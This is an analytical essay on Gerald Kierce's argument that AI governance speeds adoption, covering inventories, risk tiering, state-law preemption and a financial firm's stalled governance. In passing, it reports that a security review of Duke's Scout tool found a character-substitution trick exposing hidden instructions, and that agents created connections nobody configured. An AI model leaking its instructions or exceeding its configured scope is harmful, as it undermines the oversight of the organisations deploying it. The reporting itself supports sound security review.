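# Gerald Kierce's argument that AI governance speeds AI adoption

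## Who Gerald Kierce is and what he argues

Gerald Kierce is the co-founder and chief executive of Trustible, a company in the Washington, D.C. area that sells software for AI governance. He comes from San Juan, Puerto Rico, and spent nearly a decade at FiscalNote, a provider of policy and market information, according to his biography in The Tesoro AI Podcast's *AI Governance and Responsible Innovation* (2024). He worked there in customer success, product marketing and corporate development, served as chief of staff, and finally became vice president and general manager of the AI Solutions division. His co-founder and Trustible's chief technology officer, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, is a machine learning engineer who also came from FiscalNote. The two publicly launched the company on 19 April 2023, with $1.6 million from investors.

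Kierce argues that companies which govern their AI well end up using more of it, and sooner. His company, Trustible, sells software for AI governance. *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in an OECD catalogue, describes a product that helps an organisation list its uses of AI, identify the risks of each and follow guided workflows. *How Trustible Helps Agencies Get AI Governance Done, Starting Day One*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, offers public agencies Trustible's risk assessments and its workflows for intake, in which an employee proposes a use of AI and supplies the facts needed to review it. Any manager Kierce persuades is a possible customer, which doesn't make him wrong but is a good reason to want evidence from people who have no financial interest in the answer.

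### Governance, use cases and adoption

AI governance means the rules, reviews, records and responsibilities an organisation uses to choose and monitor its AI. At a hospital or an insurer, this can be as mundane as a form that an employee fills in before connecting a chatbot to customer records, a group of colleagues who read the form, and a named person who is accountable for the results.

A review usually covers a use case, meaning one application of AI to one task, such as summarising customer calls. The same model can serve many use cases, and the possible harm varies enormously between them. Kierce gave an example in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), a joint interview with Gamino-Cheong for the Coalition for Health AI, a membership body that develops frameworks for AI in medicine. Recording a conversation between a patient and a doctor carries different risks from recording a call for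 internal communication, even if the software is identical. He said risk often depends more on the use case than on the model. If so, the organisation using the model has to do some of the governing, rather than leaving it all to the model's maker.

Adoption means using AI regularly in an organisation's work, not just trying it out, so an organisation can run many successful trials without adopting anything. In the same interview, Kierce said that the innovation team at a large hospital system tends to understand AI and know how to supervise it, but that once a tool moves into everyday work, its users may not know when to override it and need training.

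### The claim from 2023 to 2026

Kierce initially emphasized trust rather than speed. In the launch announcement from Trustible (2023), he said that "societal trust in AI is critical in ensuring the technology is benefiting humanity", and he described the product as a way for legal and technical teams to foster transparency, accountability and trust. The rest of the announcement focused on regulation. The company cited an Accenture survey in which 77% of enterprises called future AI regulation a top priority and only 6% had built the capabilities to govern AI responsibly, and it offered to fill that gap. The announcement promised that customers could adopt AI "confidently", but it did not say they could adopt it faster.

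By March 2024 he had a fuller case. Asked in RAI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024) why organisations should make governance a priority, he gave three reasons:

1. It is good business and leads to better AI products. Here he cited figures from the research firm Gartner on revenue and costs, and added: "Done correctly, responsible AI governance can be an accelerant of AI adoption."
2. Regulation will require it. The European Union's AI Act was then "around the corner", and organisations that waited would risk paying more to retrofit compliance onto systems already in use.
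3. It is the right thing to do.

Only the first of these is a claim about adoption. A company could accept the moral reason, or accept that complying with the law costs less if done early, and still believe that governance slows it down. The legal reason also depends on a forecast, since early compliance saves money only if the law arrives in roughly the form the company prepared for. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law built around notices. According to the privacy group EPIC, the new law dropped many of the earlier safety and testing requirements. A company that had prepared early for those requirements did some work that the law no longer called for.

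The 2024 statement applies only to governance that is "done correctly." One company with a slow review board would otherwise be a counterexample, but this qualifier always lets a defender reply that the company did governance wrong. The claim can be tested only if someone specifies in advance what correct governance consists of.

When the company raised another $4.6 million in June 2025, Kierce dropped the qualification and praised investors who shared his conviction that governance is "a strategic enabler of AI adoption". In the same announcement, Trustible (2025) called its software a critical accelerator of adoption and reported that one Fortune 500 maker of consumer goods had doubled its number of AI use cases since becoming a customer. This is weak evidence, because the company named neither the customer nor the starting number and made no comparison with similar firms that hadn't bought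 the software, at a time when AI use was growing quickly anyway. The total can also double while the amount of AI in use stays the same, because an organisation that starts to keep a proper list will find uses of AI it did not know about.

Later that month, Kierce made a more modest statement in *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* (Bedford, 2025). He said the company hoped to prove that innovation and governance "can thrive side by side", which could be true even if neither helps the other.

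Kierce made the boldest version of his argument in the Coalition for Health AI interview in March 2026. He advised health systems to see governance as an enabler rather than a bottleneck, and said that organisations that put structured governance in place "often dramatically increase the number of use cases they're able to deploy". He gave no figures, and the interviewer did not ask for any (Trustible is a member of both the coalition and the RAI Institute, and both interviews are profiles of members). He did say more than before about how governance goes wrong. A hospital system may have hundreds or even thousands of use cases and only a handful of people to review them, and traditional processes "simply don't scale". His remedy was automation combined with human expertise, which is close to his own product. He thus conceded that governance is a bottleneck when it has too few reviewers and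 too much paperwork.

### Two routes from governance to adoption

Kierce tends to speak of trust and speed together. He told CHAI, for example, that governance helps move ideas into "trusted, real-world deployments more efficiently". This combines two causal claims, that governance builds trust in AI and that it speeds deployment, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

On the trust route, which Kierce emphasised in 2023, customers, employees or the general public learn that an organisation checks its AI systems, so they trust those systems more and use them more. This requires that people know the governance exists, that knowing about it raises their trust, and that distrust was what held them back. People may not know about the governance, since most of it consists of internal records that no customer sees. Distrust may also not be the obstacle. A nurse who ignores a tool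 because it is slow will still ignore it after an excellent risk review. The best test would compare similar groups of users, only some of whom learn about the safeguards, and measure both what they do with the tool and what they say about it.

The word "trust" also poses a difficulty. Kierce advises each organisation to define it for itself, and accepts that a hospital, an insurer and a maker of medical devices may define it differently. That is sensible advice to a client, but it means that a finding about trust in one setting may not apply in another.

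The approval route works inside the organisation and doesn't require anyone to feel differently about AI. Projects are often delayed because nobody knows who can approve them, or because lawyers reject them out of fear of the unknown. A clear process tells employees what to submit and reviewers what to look for, so decisions come sooner and with fewer surprises. Gamino-Cheong explained this more concretely in the same interview, saying that existing privacy and security protections often already cover most of the risks that worry a review team, and that the team has far less to examine once it sees this.

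Kierce's claim that governance speeds AI adoption requires that approval is the obstacle, rather than poor data, a small budget or a tool that does not work very well. The time from proposal to decision must fall once the governance process is in place, and approved projects must reach regular use and stay there. A fair test would count the proposals that reviewers rejected and the ones that employees abandoned when they saw the form. It would also have to account for reverse causation, because a company that uses a lot of AI has more reason to buy governance software.

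Whether governance speeds adoption depends a lot on what the organisation did before. If employees could already start using any tool they liked immediately, a review can only add time. But almost any working process will be faster than a legal department that refused everything by default. That situation is more likely in regulated fields such as healthcare, insurance and financial services, where most of Kierce's customers are, so his experience may have little bearing on a design studio or a small retailer.

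The two routes can also conflict. A hospital that publishes long, thorough reviews of each system might win over patients while its projects wait months for approval. A hospital that approves low-risk tools in a day may deploy many of them without patients hearing about the process.

### From company rules to state laws

Trustible's team has applied the same reasoning to legislation. On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. Supporters said this would protect innovation from overly prescriptive rules. Trustible predicted the opposite in *Moratorium on AI would have a negative impact on AI adoption*, a newsletter article signed by the team rather than by Kierce.

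The team thought Congress was unlikely to regulate AI in the coming years. If Congress also stopped the states from regulating it, no legislature in the country would be writing safeguards for AI. The public, already sceptical according to a poll the team cited, would take the freeze as a sign that the technology was unsafe and use it less. The team called this wariness a "trust gap" and saw it in Americans' wish for companies to slow down and get AI right the first time. It also wrote, without giving a source, that most enterprises prefer AI to be regulated because regulation clarifies their liability. It noted that a moratorium would not free American companies from foreign laws such as the EU AI Act, and that states might use their general laws as a workaround, which would leave businesses less certain than before.

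The claim about the public extends the trust route to the whole country and has the same weakness. It depends on people knowing whether their state has an AI law and deciding partly on that basis whether to use AI. The claim about liability belongs to the approval route and is more plausible, since a company lawyer who knows what the law requires can approve a project sooner. Trustible has an interest here too, because AI laws create demand for software that helps companies comply with them.

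Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for the moratorium in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending in the United States and predicted a patchwork of rules that would damage investment, competition, product development and the formation of new businesses. That number overstates the current burden on companies, because pending measures are not yet law and many bills fail. His stronger point is that a moratorium on AI-specific rules would leave in place the common law and state laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights and product defects. The Trustible team had warned of a "10 year freeze on any safeguards". By Thierer's account that warning is wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with the team's own remark that states could fall back on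 other laws.

In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that a pause on state AI rules would have given regulators time to learn. While a technology is new and few people understand it, he wrote, companies can exaggerate its dangers and lobby for rules that hurt their competitors, especially open-source developers. As evidence that regulators improve with time, he pointed to Texas, where lawmakers cut back an early draft before the governor signed it, and to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill imposing safety requirements on the most advanced models. Ng compared that bill to holding the maker of a hammer liable for what someone does with it. He argued that a pause would also have spared businesses "large and small" a patchwork of state rules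 that they would find hard to comply with. He conceded that ten years for all state rules was perhaps too much, and suggested two years for the most problematic proposals.

Ng is closer to Kierce than their dispute suggests. He favours rules on harmful applications and objects mainly to rules on the underlying technology, while Kierce locates most of the risk in the use case. Their remaining disagreement is empirical. State laws may add to the cost of building and selling AI, and they may also reassure buyers, but neither side measured the size of either effect. The liability argument does not clearly favour state laws. A company that operates nationwide has more to review if it must check each use case against dozens of different laws, so it would want one clear rule. The public may also prefer a single rule. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reports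 that a poll by Morning Consult and the industry group TechNet found most Americans in favour of a national standard.

### Federal pre-emption up to December 2026

Trustible's prediction about adoption has not been tested, because Congress has so far declined to pre-empt (override) state AI laws with federal law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from the budget bill, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later. Republicans tried again that autumn, but Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill too, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

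The administration then acted alone. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. He also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of such laws, as Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* set out. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force needs a legal theory that judges will accept. It could use the dormant commerce clause, under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. A commentator at LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the state laws most often mentioned in the debate would probably survive such a challenge.

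In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the task force or the agency would win a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Six months after the executive order, states were regulating AI more, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

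The leading bill in Congress is now much narrower than the moratorium of 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith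 (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard could follow.

The FRONTIER Act might change little for the organisations that Kierce advises. Its savings clauses, which list what the bill leaves alone, protect state rules for deployers and users of AI. A hospital that buys a transcription tool is a deployer, so its state legislature could still set rules for how it reviews that tool if the bill passes.

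## How inventories, intake and review are meant to speed approval

Suppose a clinic asks its hospital to buy that transcription tool to write up conversations between patients and doctors. Kierce and Gamino-Cheong have each described parts of the process such a request should go through. The table lists those parts in order and adds the likely causes of delay.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where delay arises |
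|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal or discovery | An employee's request, or a search of software already in use | A description of the task, tool, users and data | Employees put off a long form |
| Inventory | That description | An entry in a shared list | Missing facts about the vendor or model |
| Business owner | The entry | A named person answerable for the results | No department wants the job |
| Risk tiering | Answers about data, users and possible harm | A light review or a full one | Arguments over the tier |
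| Matching protections | The risks, and the safeguards the hospital already has | The risks that still need work | Nobody has written the safeguards down |
| Decision | Remaining risks and expected benefits | Approval, conditions or refusal | The committee seldom meets |
| Monitoring | Logs, complaints and news of changes | Continued use, a new review or withdrawal | Repeat reviews compete with new proposals |

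In the CHAI interview, Kierce likened Trustible's software to TurboTax, the American program that leads people through a tax return question by question. A hospital with no set process may do much of the same work by email, starting from scratch for each project. Much of the promised saving comes from doing that work once and reusing it.

### Listing what is in use

An AI inventory is a maintained list of an organisation's AI use cases, models and vendors. Some entries begin as proposals, while others describe shadow AI, meaning AI that employees were already using without the organisation's knowledge or approval.

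Software makers also add AI to products that a hospital bought years ago. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes health IT leaders at a Los Angeles meeting complaining that new AI products go before a committee, while AI switched on inside an ERP, the software that runs an organisation's finances and purchasing, does not. Employees can also now build tools themselves. Josephson's *AI governance has to follow the work* (2026) cites an Oracle product manager who described someone building an application in a day with AI's help. A hospital that lists only what it buys will miss both kinds of AI.

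Building the inventory doesn't speed up approval at first, because each discovery adds a use case to review. It saves time later, when a second clinic asks for the transcription tool and the reviewer can start from the first clinic's file.

Proposals enter the list through intake, where the difficulty is deciding how much to ask. IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, addressed this in a conference session, *What is the “Perfect” AI Use Case Intake Process?* (2025), which Trustible sponsored and which had Gamino-Cheong on the panel. According to the session's description, employees who face too many questions at the start give poor answers or avoid the process. If the form asks too few, reviewers lack the context they need and have to spend time going back for it.

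The session's remedy was a tiered intake, in which the first questions quickly identify the high-risk proposals that need more attention. This works if employees know which facts matter, but someone who writes "transcribes calls" may not think to mention that the calls are with patients. The AI programme at the University of California, San Diego, deals with this by holding a meeting every other Friday, described in TritonAI's *AI Use-Case Meeting*. Staff present an idea for 5 to 60 minutes and leave with a defined use case and a recommendation on whether to proceed. A facilitator can ask whether patients are involved. The programme's measures sensibly include both time to decision and completeness of intake, because a long form makes intake more complete but slows the decision.

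### Why the tier depends on the use case

Risk tiering sorts use cases by possible harm, so that low-risk ones get a light review and high-risk ones a full review. Kierce's example of the two recordings shows why he sorts use cases rather than models. If the software makes a mistake transcribing an internal call, someone may be given the wrong task in the meeting notes. If it makes a mistake transcribing a patient, a wrong dose may enter the medical record and affect treatment. The patient recording also contains private health information. A review of the model alone would give both uses the same score, so the hospital would either waste effort on the internal call or review the patient recording too lightly.

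Considering how the AI will be used also lets the hospital ask what it would replace. Kierce told CHAI that organisations should weigh benefits as well as harms, and that the added risk from AI may sometimes be lower than the risk from the human alternative. Doctors who write up notes from memory in the evening, for example, also make mistakes.

It isn't always clear, though, where one use case ends and another begins. Josephson discusses software that Oracle is developing for referrals, the requests that send a patient from one doctor to another. The system may read a document, suggest a destination, place the referral in a queue or update a record. An inventory could list all of this as "automating intake". But reading a document only helps staff understand it, while updating a record changes something other people rely on. A single tier for the whole job will be too strict for the reading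 or too lenient for the updating. The choice of model also matters, because two transcription tools can differ in how often they invent text.

In *Bottleneck to breakthrough* (2026), a podcast episode from OneTrust, another seller of governance software, Bryan McGowan described how software can assign the risk tier. McGowan leads work on trusted AI at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Employees answer questions about the system's type, underlying technology and connections to company data, and about any relevant regulation. Preset rules turn the answers into a rating such as low, moderate, high or unacceptable, and select the safeguards that the project needs. This avoids a good deal of argument, but a badly written rule will misjudge every similar proposal in the same way, and nobody will look closely at the ones it wrongly rates as low.

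### Counting the protections already in place

Gamino-Cheong gives the most specific account of how governance could save time. He told CHAI that teams don't always recognise their existing privacy and security protections as formal answers to AI risks, so intake forms grow longer and adoption slows. Once a team maps its protections to the risks, it may find that only a few of the perceived risks need attention (he gave two or three out of twenty as an illustration), and it can repeat the pattern for other use cases.

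For the transcription tool, the hospital might already encrypt recordings, limit who can open a patient's file and hold its vendors to strict terms on health data. The reviewers could then concentrate on invented text and whether patients agree to be recorded. This shortens the review without lowering the standard, provided that the existing protections work and cover the new tool.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that searches a patient's record and answers questions with citations. An early standalone version relied on Duke's main record system to decide which patients' files a user could see, and did not enforce those limits itself. A list of existing protections would have made the risk look already handled. Duke's security reviewers treated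 it as a problem, and the developers fixed it before the wider launch.

On the OneTrust podcast, McGowan gave a second reason for caution. In most of the governance documents he sees, someone merely submits or certifies that a safeguard exists or that a test took place. When KPMG tested the safeguards at one financial services client, some did not work, and the client had to raise this with its technology suppliers. Someone therefore has to test the protections on the map, which takes up part of the time saved, though the saving can still be large if one test serves many use cases.

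### From review to decision

A committee or a designated reviewer then approves the use, attaches conditions or refuses it. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises health systems to give their oversight groups real authority and to have them meet often enough to keep pace with AI. It warns that "governance that can't say no isn't governance." Time to approval is a poor measure of success by itself, because a committee could shorten it by approving everything.

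Scout's timetable at Duke shows how long a careful approval can take. A randomised trial ran from September to December 2025, and a limited launch for staff outside the trial began on 22 September. The formal security and governance review ran from January to April 2026. Security approval came on 3 April, and by 27 April the compliance office and the committee that oversees algorithms used in clinical decisions had given their confirmation. Duke opened the tool to 8,306 eligible accounts on 9 July, after a required course that took about 11 minutes on average.

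During the four months of review, people already enrolled kept using Scout, and groups from the cancer centre, the transplant centre and hospital medicine joined them, all under a research protocol that required consent and training. Yeh and colleagues recommend governance "proportional to reach", meaning that checks should grow with the number of users. This adds a second criterion to Kierce's sorting by use case, because the same tool doing the same task may deserve a light check for 20 volunteers and a full one for 8,000 clinicians.

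The review also found that a trick with substituted characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than intended, and that the audit logs needed independent verification. Testers tried to extract data across patients but could not. Yeh and colleagues work at the institute that built Scout, so they are not neutral about it, but their account doesn't suggest that a tool that reads patient records should be approved in a few days.

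### Can tiering clear the queue?

In a November 2025 report, the health technology research firm Elion found that health systems were receiving nearly three proposals for AI projects for every two their committees decided on. Two-thirds of health systems involved at least 15 people in governance, yet more than 75% had two or fewer dedicated staff to run it.

In an invented example of tiering, a hospital receives 300 proposals a year and has enough staff for 120 full reviews. Low-risk proposals get a light review, which takes a tenth of the effort of a full one. If *N* is the number of proposals and *p* is the share that is low-risk, the yearly load, measured in full reviews, is *N*(1 − *p*) + 0.1*Np*.

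| Invented scenario | Use cases to review | Load in full reviews | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full review for everything | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Tiering, 70% low-risk | 300 | 111 | 0 |
| The same, after the inventory uncovers 100 more uses | 400 | 148 | 28 |
| Tiering, 55% low-risk | 300 | about 152 | about 32 |

In the second row, tiering removes the whole queue but leaves spare capacity for only nine full reviews a year. The 100 extra uses found during the inventory then bring the queue back. Even if such a discovery happens only once, the hospital will need more than three further years to clear the shortfall at that rate.

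The result also depends heavily on the share of low-risk proposals, which must be at least two-thirds for the queue to clear. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system that built its AI review into its existing process for technology requests, told This Week Health that "a little more than half" of its requests are low-risk. If that means 55%, the invented hospital would have 135 high-risk proposals, more than it can handle even if it approves everything else without review. It would need to make full reviews quicker as well, which it could do by reusing existing protections. If that cut the effort of each full review by a quarter, the load would fall to about 118 and the queue would clear.

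Overworked reviewers are more tempted to leave borderline uses in the low tier when there is little spare capacity. In the 70% scenario, moving ten of these uses to the high tier adds nine full reviews and takes up all the spare capacity. Kierce's answer is education. He told CHAI that committees drawn from several teams build a shared understanding of the technology. This helps reviewers recognise risks but does little about the pressure to overlook them. A hospital could give a random sample of its low-risk uses a full review, though these reviews would also have to come out of the 120.

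The drop from 300 to 111 is a reduction in work for a hospital that gives every proposal a full review, but a hospital that previously reviewed nothing would take on new work equal to 111 full reviews.

McGowan described a real case of the first kind on the OneTrust podcast. A large technology company had based its AI governance policy on recognised standards and applied the same manual review to every system. Reviews took 30 to 45 days on average, and a couple of hundred systems were waiting. McGowan pointed out that a team that handles five to ten systems a month will never catch up if the backlog grows by 20 to 30. KPMG held a workshop over several days where the reviewers designed a fast path for low-risk systems, and it also recommended collecting information automatically. Most reviews then took two weeks or less.

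This large improvement fits Kierce's argument well, but the company introduced tiering and automation together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. McGowan did not say whether the backlog disappeared or whether more systems reached regular use. The source also has a commercial interest, because KPMG markets a joint product that combines its risk-tiered frameworks with OneTrust's software.

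Kierce has a 90-day plan for companies that already use AI but have no governance programme. At the old pace of McGowan's client, such a company could complete only 15 to 30 full reviews in that time. If it had hundreds of AI uses, it would have to spend the 90 days listing and sorting them, and fully review only the most dangerous.

### When the system changes after approval

Kierce calls the shift from one-off approval to continuous monitoring and incident handling "Year Two". By then, the approved transcription tool may run on a different model. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that vendors often disclose little about what changed between versions, so organisations have to assess the changes themselves. Many are not set up to do this. According to Digital Health Insights, almost all health systems now have a committee and a validation study when they launch a tool, but it is much less clear who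 checks it eighteen months later.

Reviewing everything again at fixed intervals would take a lot of work. A March 2025 Trustible newsletter, *Understanding the Risks of AI Hallucinations in Medicine*, proposes that organisations decide in advance which events, such as a new model version or a customer's report of a possible incident, should trigger which response. Trustible also lists how often each event is likely to occur, who is likely to trigger it and whether it will have a big effect on the results. Organisations can then focus on the systems that have changed, as long as somebody notices the change.

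Some evidence supports putting monitoring first. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that internal monitoring was the measure most closely associated with accountable behaviour after deployment. It projected that compliance with the EU AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if other organisations matched those that monitored their systems. The projection is based on only 24 incidents. Organisations that monitor their AI are probably more careful in other ways, and the Act itself requires monitoring of high-risk systems, so part of the association may be true by definition.

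AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human direction, make a one-off approval even less useful. A reviewer can check a transcript against a recording. But McGowan said on the OneTrust podcast that if one agent calls on four or five others before anyone sees a result, the reviewer also needs a log that nobody can alter, to check that the agents took the right steps. He mentioned a study by KPMG and the University of Amsterdam in which agents created connections that nobody had initially configured, which makes the description in the inventory out of date.

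Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, argue that agents have outpaced general-purpose methods for classifying AI risk. Their alternative scores an agent on twelve dimensions and places it in one of three tiers, each with recommended controls. Their illustrative example explains the method but doesn't show that it predicts harm. A health system can also restrict what an agent may do. According to the American Hospital Association, WellSpan's telephone agent handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician present, but within narrow limits. Such limits make it easier to notice when an agent has gone beyond the use the committee approved.

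Kierce again proposes automation alongside human experts, and Trustible's software updates its risk assessments as new research, guidance and incidents appear. Software can flag a new model version quickly, but someone still has to judge whether the tool remains safe for patients. The invented hospital has nine spare reviews for this work, so if more than nine of the year's 90 high-risk uses change enough to need a second full review that year, new proposals will start to wait again.

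## Generative AI policies and who should own AI risk

A hospital can also shorten the queue by writing a generative AI policy that tells staff what they may do without asking. Such a policy covers tools that produce text, images or code on request. Kierce thinks ordinary software policies don't suit these tools well. Those policies tend to approve a product once for everyone who has a licence, whatever they use it for, and the approval doesn't cover AI that a vendor adds later.

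Kierce's diagnosis implies quite a lot about what a policy has to settle, though it isn't a template. The table separates the points he or his company makes from those that only follow from them.

| What to settle | Why generative AI raises it | Whose point |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | One model serves tasks with different risks | Inferred from Kierce's view that risk depends on the use case |
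| Data that staff may enter | Staff can paste anything into a chatbot | Inferred from his example of the two recordings |
| Vendor features | An update can add AI to an approved product | Kierce |
| Human checking | Fluent text can hide mistakes | Kierce's company |
| Staff training | Later users know less about AI than early adopters | Kierce |
| When a use needs review | Models, data and tasks change | Kierce's company |

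Rules on tasks and data work best together. A hospital might let anyone draft an internal notice with an approved chatbot, allow patient data only in tools that its security team has tested, and send anything that affects treatment to the committee. An employee can apply rules like these in a few seconds. If the policy only tells staff to use AI responsibly, cautious employees will ask permission for everything and the rest will guess what is allowed.

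Vague rules on checking have the same problem. According to TDWI's *What an Organizational AI Policy Actually Needs to Cover* (2026), employees will interpret an instruction to review AI outputs differently unless the policy defines a review. TDWI, which trains data professionals, also wants policies to cover when staff must disclose that they used AI, since the requirement may differ for a client contract and an internal memo. The US Department of the Interior (2026), for example, says that official content should carry a citation if generative AI produced or significantly influenced it. The department also plans to explore rewards for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up progress, which is close to Kierce's idea of governance as an enabler.

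### AI that arrives in an update

The rule on vendor features is hard to enforce because no employee has to propose a feature before it appears. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center at IAPP, described a routine system update that suddenly gives an organisation an AI chatbot able to take actions. The organisation may add the chatbot to its inventory only after the update.

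Trustible's *AI models, committees, reliance, and safety* (2025) offers a more radical answer, suggesting that large enterprises may come to prefer "bringing your own model". They would run their own models in the cloud and connect them to the software they already use, instead of using the AI each vendor supplies. They could then monitor use efficiently, apply their own privacy protections and limits, and stop paying a per-user premium for features that few people use. Trustible's team expected resistance from vendors that treat their prompts as proprietary, have fine-tuned their models or make money by reselling AI.

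The team also assumed that performance would barely change if the two models were similar. That is plausible for summarising a document, but doubtful for the hospital's transcription tool if the vendor has tuned its model on medical speech. The hospital would still have to review each use, which is where Kierce thinks most of the risk lies. It would be easier to require vendors by contract to announce new AI features and leave them off until the hospital has reviewed them.

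### What happened at FinCo

A detailed policy can still make matters worse. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), a briefing from the Center for Information Systems Research at MIT's Sloan School of Management, reports that this happened at a global financial services firm it calls FinCo. After generative AI took off in late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved tools to draft messages to clients, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives worried about data breaches and breaking regulations, and the board asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of stakeholders.

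FinCo also set up review committees drawn from several departments. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. The firm built FinGPT, an internal gateway to approved language models, for safe experiments. It blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

A year later, innovation "had ground to a halt". The policy was out of date by the time FinCo finished it. Employees needed permission from both the legal team and a review committee just to open FinGPT, and a low-risk prototype with no sensitive data took six months to approve. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors pitched their products directly to business leaders whose official requests had stalled. Shadow AI spread more widely than before, and the board ordered an urgent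 redesign.

The committees' meeting schedules explain only part of the six-month wait for a low-risk prototype. A proposal submitted at a random time waits about two weeks for a monthly meeting and six or seven for a quarterly one. Van der Meulen and colleagues also blame the number of proposals and a lack of coordination outside the committees. FinCo's risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each had their own criteria, and a project had to satisfy all of them.

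This case undercuts Kierce's broad claim that governance enables adoption. FinCo followed many of the practices he recommends, with written principles, a policy, risk ratings and cross-departmental committees, but approved use still stalled. Staff may even have used more AI overall while the firm officially adopted very little. The case fits his narrower 2024 statement about governance "done correctly" and his later warning that traditional processes don't scale. But FinCo would have passed most checklists of good governance. It lacked a simpler approval route for low-risk work, because every proposal went to a committee and the risk rating only determined which one.

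Another highly regulated organisation in the briefing did have a lighter process for lower-risk projects. Teams with low-risk projects went ahead on their own with approved tools, medium-risk projects used platforms with preset controls, and only high-risk ones went to the full committee. It also periodically checked whether the projects' risk had changed. Van der Meulen and colleagues call this approach "minimum viable governance", meaning the least governance that manages the risk while leaving room for new opportunities.

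The centre's earlier research found that organisations good at keeping policies minimal halved their average time on complex decisions, and their teams identified new opportunities at three times the rate of their peers. But well-run organisations may do all of these things better, so the comparison doesn't prove that minimal policies caused the gains. The briefing also gives no results from FinCo's redesign, so FinCo is better evidence that heavy governance slows adoption than that light governance speeds it up.

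### One owner for each system

At FinCo, managers who sponsored AI projects faced committees where people focused on risk outnumbered those arguing for new opportunities. Many people could delay a project, and apparently none of them were accountable for the delay.

Kierce wants every AI system to have a business owner, and he says governance fails when an organisation spreads responsibility across committees. But he also told CHAI that "AI governance is a team sport", and he praises committees for building shared understanding.

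The two positions are compatible if the committee sets the rules and reviews proposals, and the owner answers for what happens afterwards. For the transcription tool, the owner might be the director of the hospital's clinics. The committee could require doctors to check every dose before they sign a note. The director would then make sure doctors have time to do it, track errors and switch the tool off if there are too many. If doctors ignored the tool, the director would also have to explain why, so at least one person would have a reason to care about both safety and use.

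While promoting its software as a remedy, Trustible's team acknowledged that committees struggle to build accountability, win support for their work and keep all their members equally informed. But FinCo's experience doesn't fully support Kierce's diagnosis. People there knew who could approve a project, because the committees had clear decision rights, but they still waited months for an answer.

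*Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, from the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, argues that a single owner for all of an organisation's AI risk is misguided, and that accountability must be explicit but distributed across business, risk, legal, technology and compliance teams. This is largely compatible with Kierce's view, because Kierce wants one owner for each system. A hospital with 300 use cases might have 50 owners. Crowe and Kierce still disagree about faults that the owner couldn't have prevented. If a badly configured server leaks the recordings, it seems odd to hold the clinic director answerable when the security team chose the settings.

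Business owners also have a conflict of interest. A director whose reputation depends on the transcription tool has a reason to play down its mistakes, and a bonus for accepting risk would add another. Many industries handle such conflicts with the "three lines" model. The people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate risk or compliance function sets limits and challenges their decisions, and internal auditors check the work of both. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* suggests ways for AI companies to adopt the model, partly to find risks that nobody is covering. Kierce's business owner belongs in the first line, and much of the committee's work belongs in the second. He leaves out the auditors, who would be useful at a hospital where the owner and the committee both want a project to succeed.

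### Who settles disputes?

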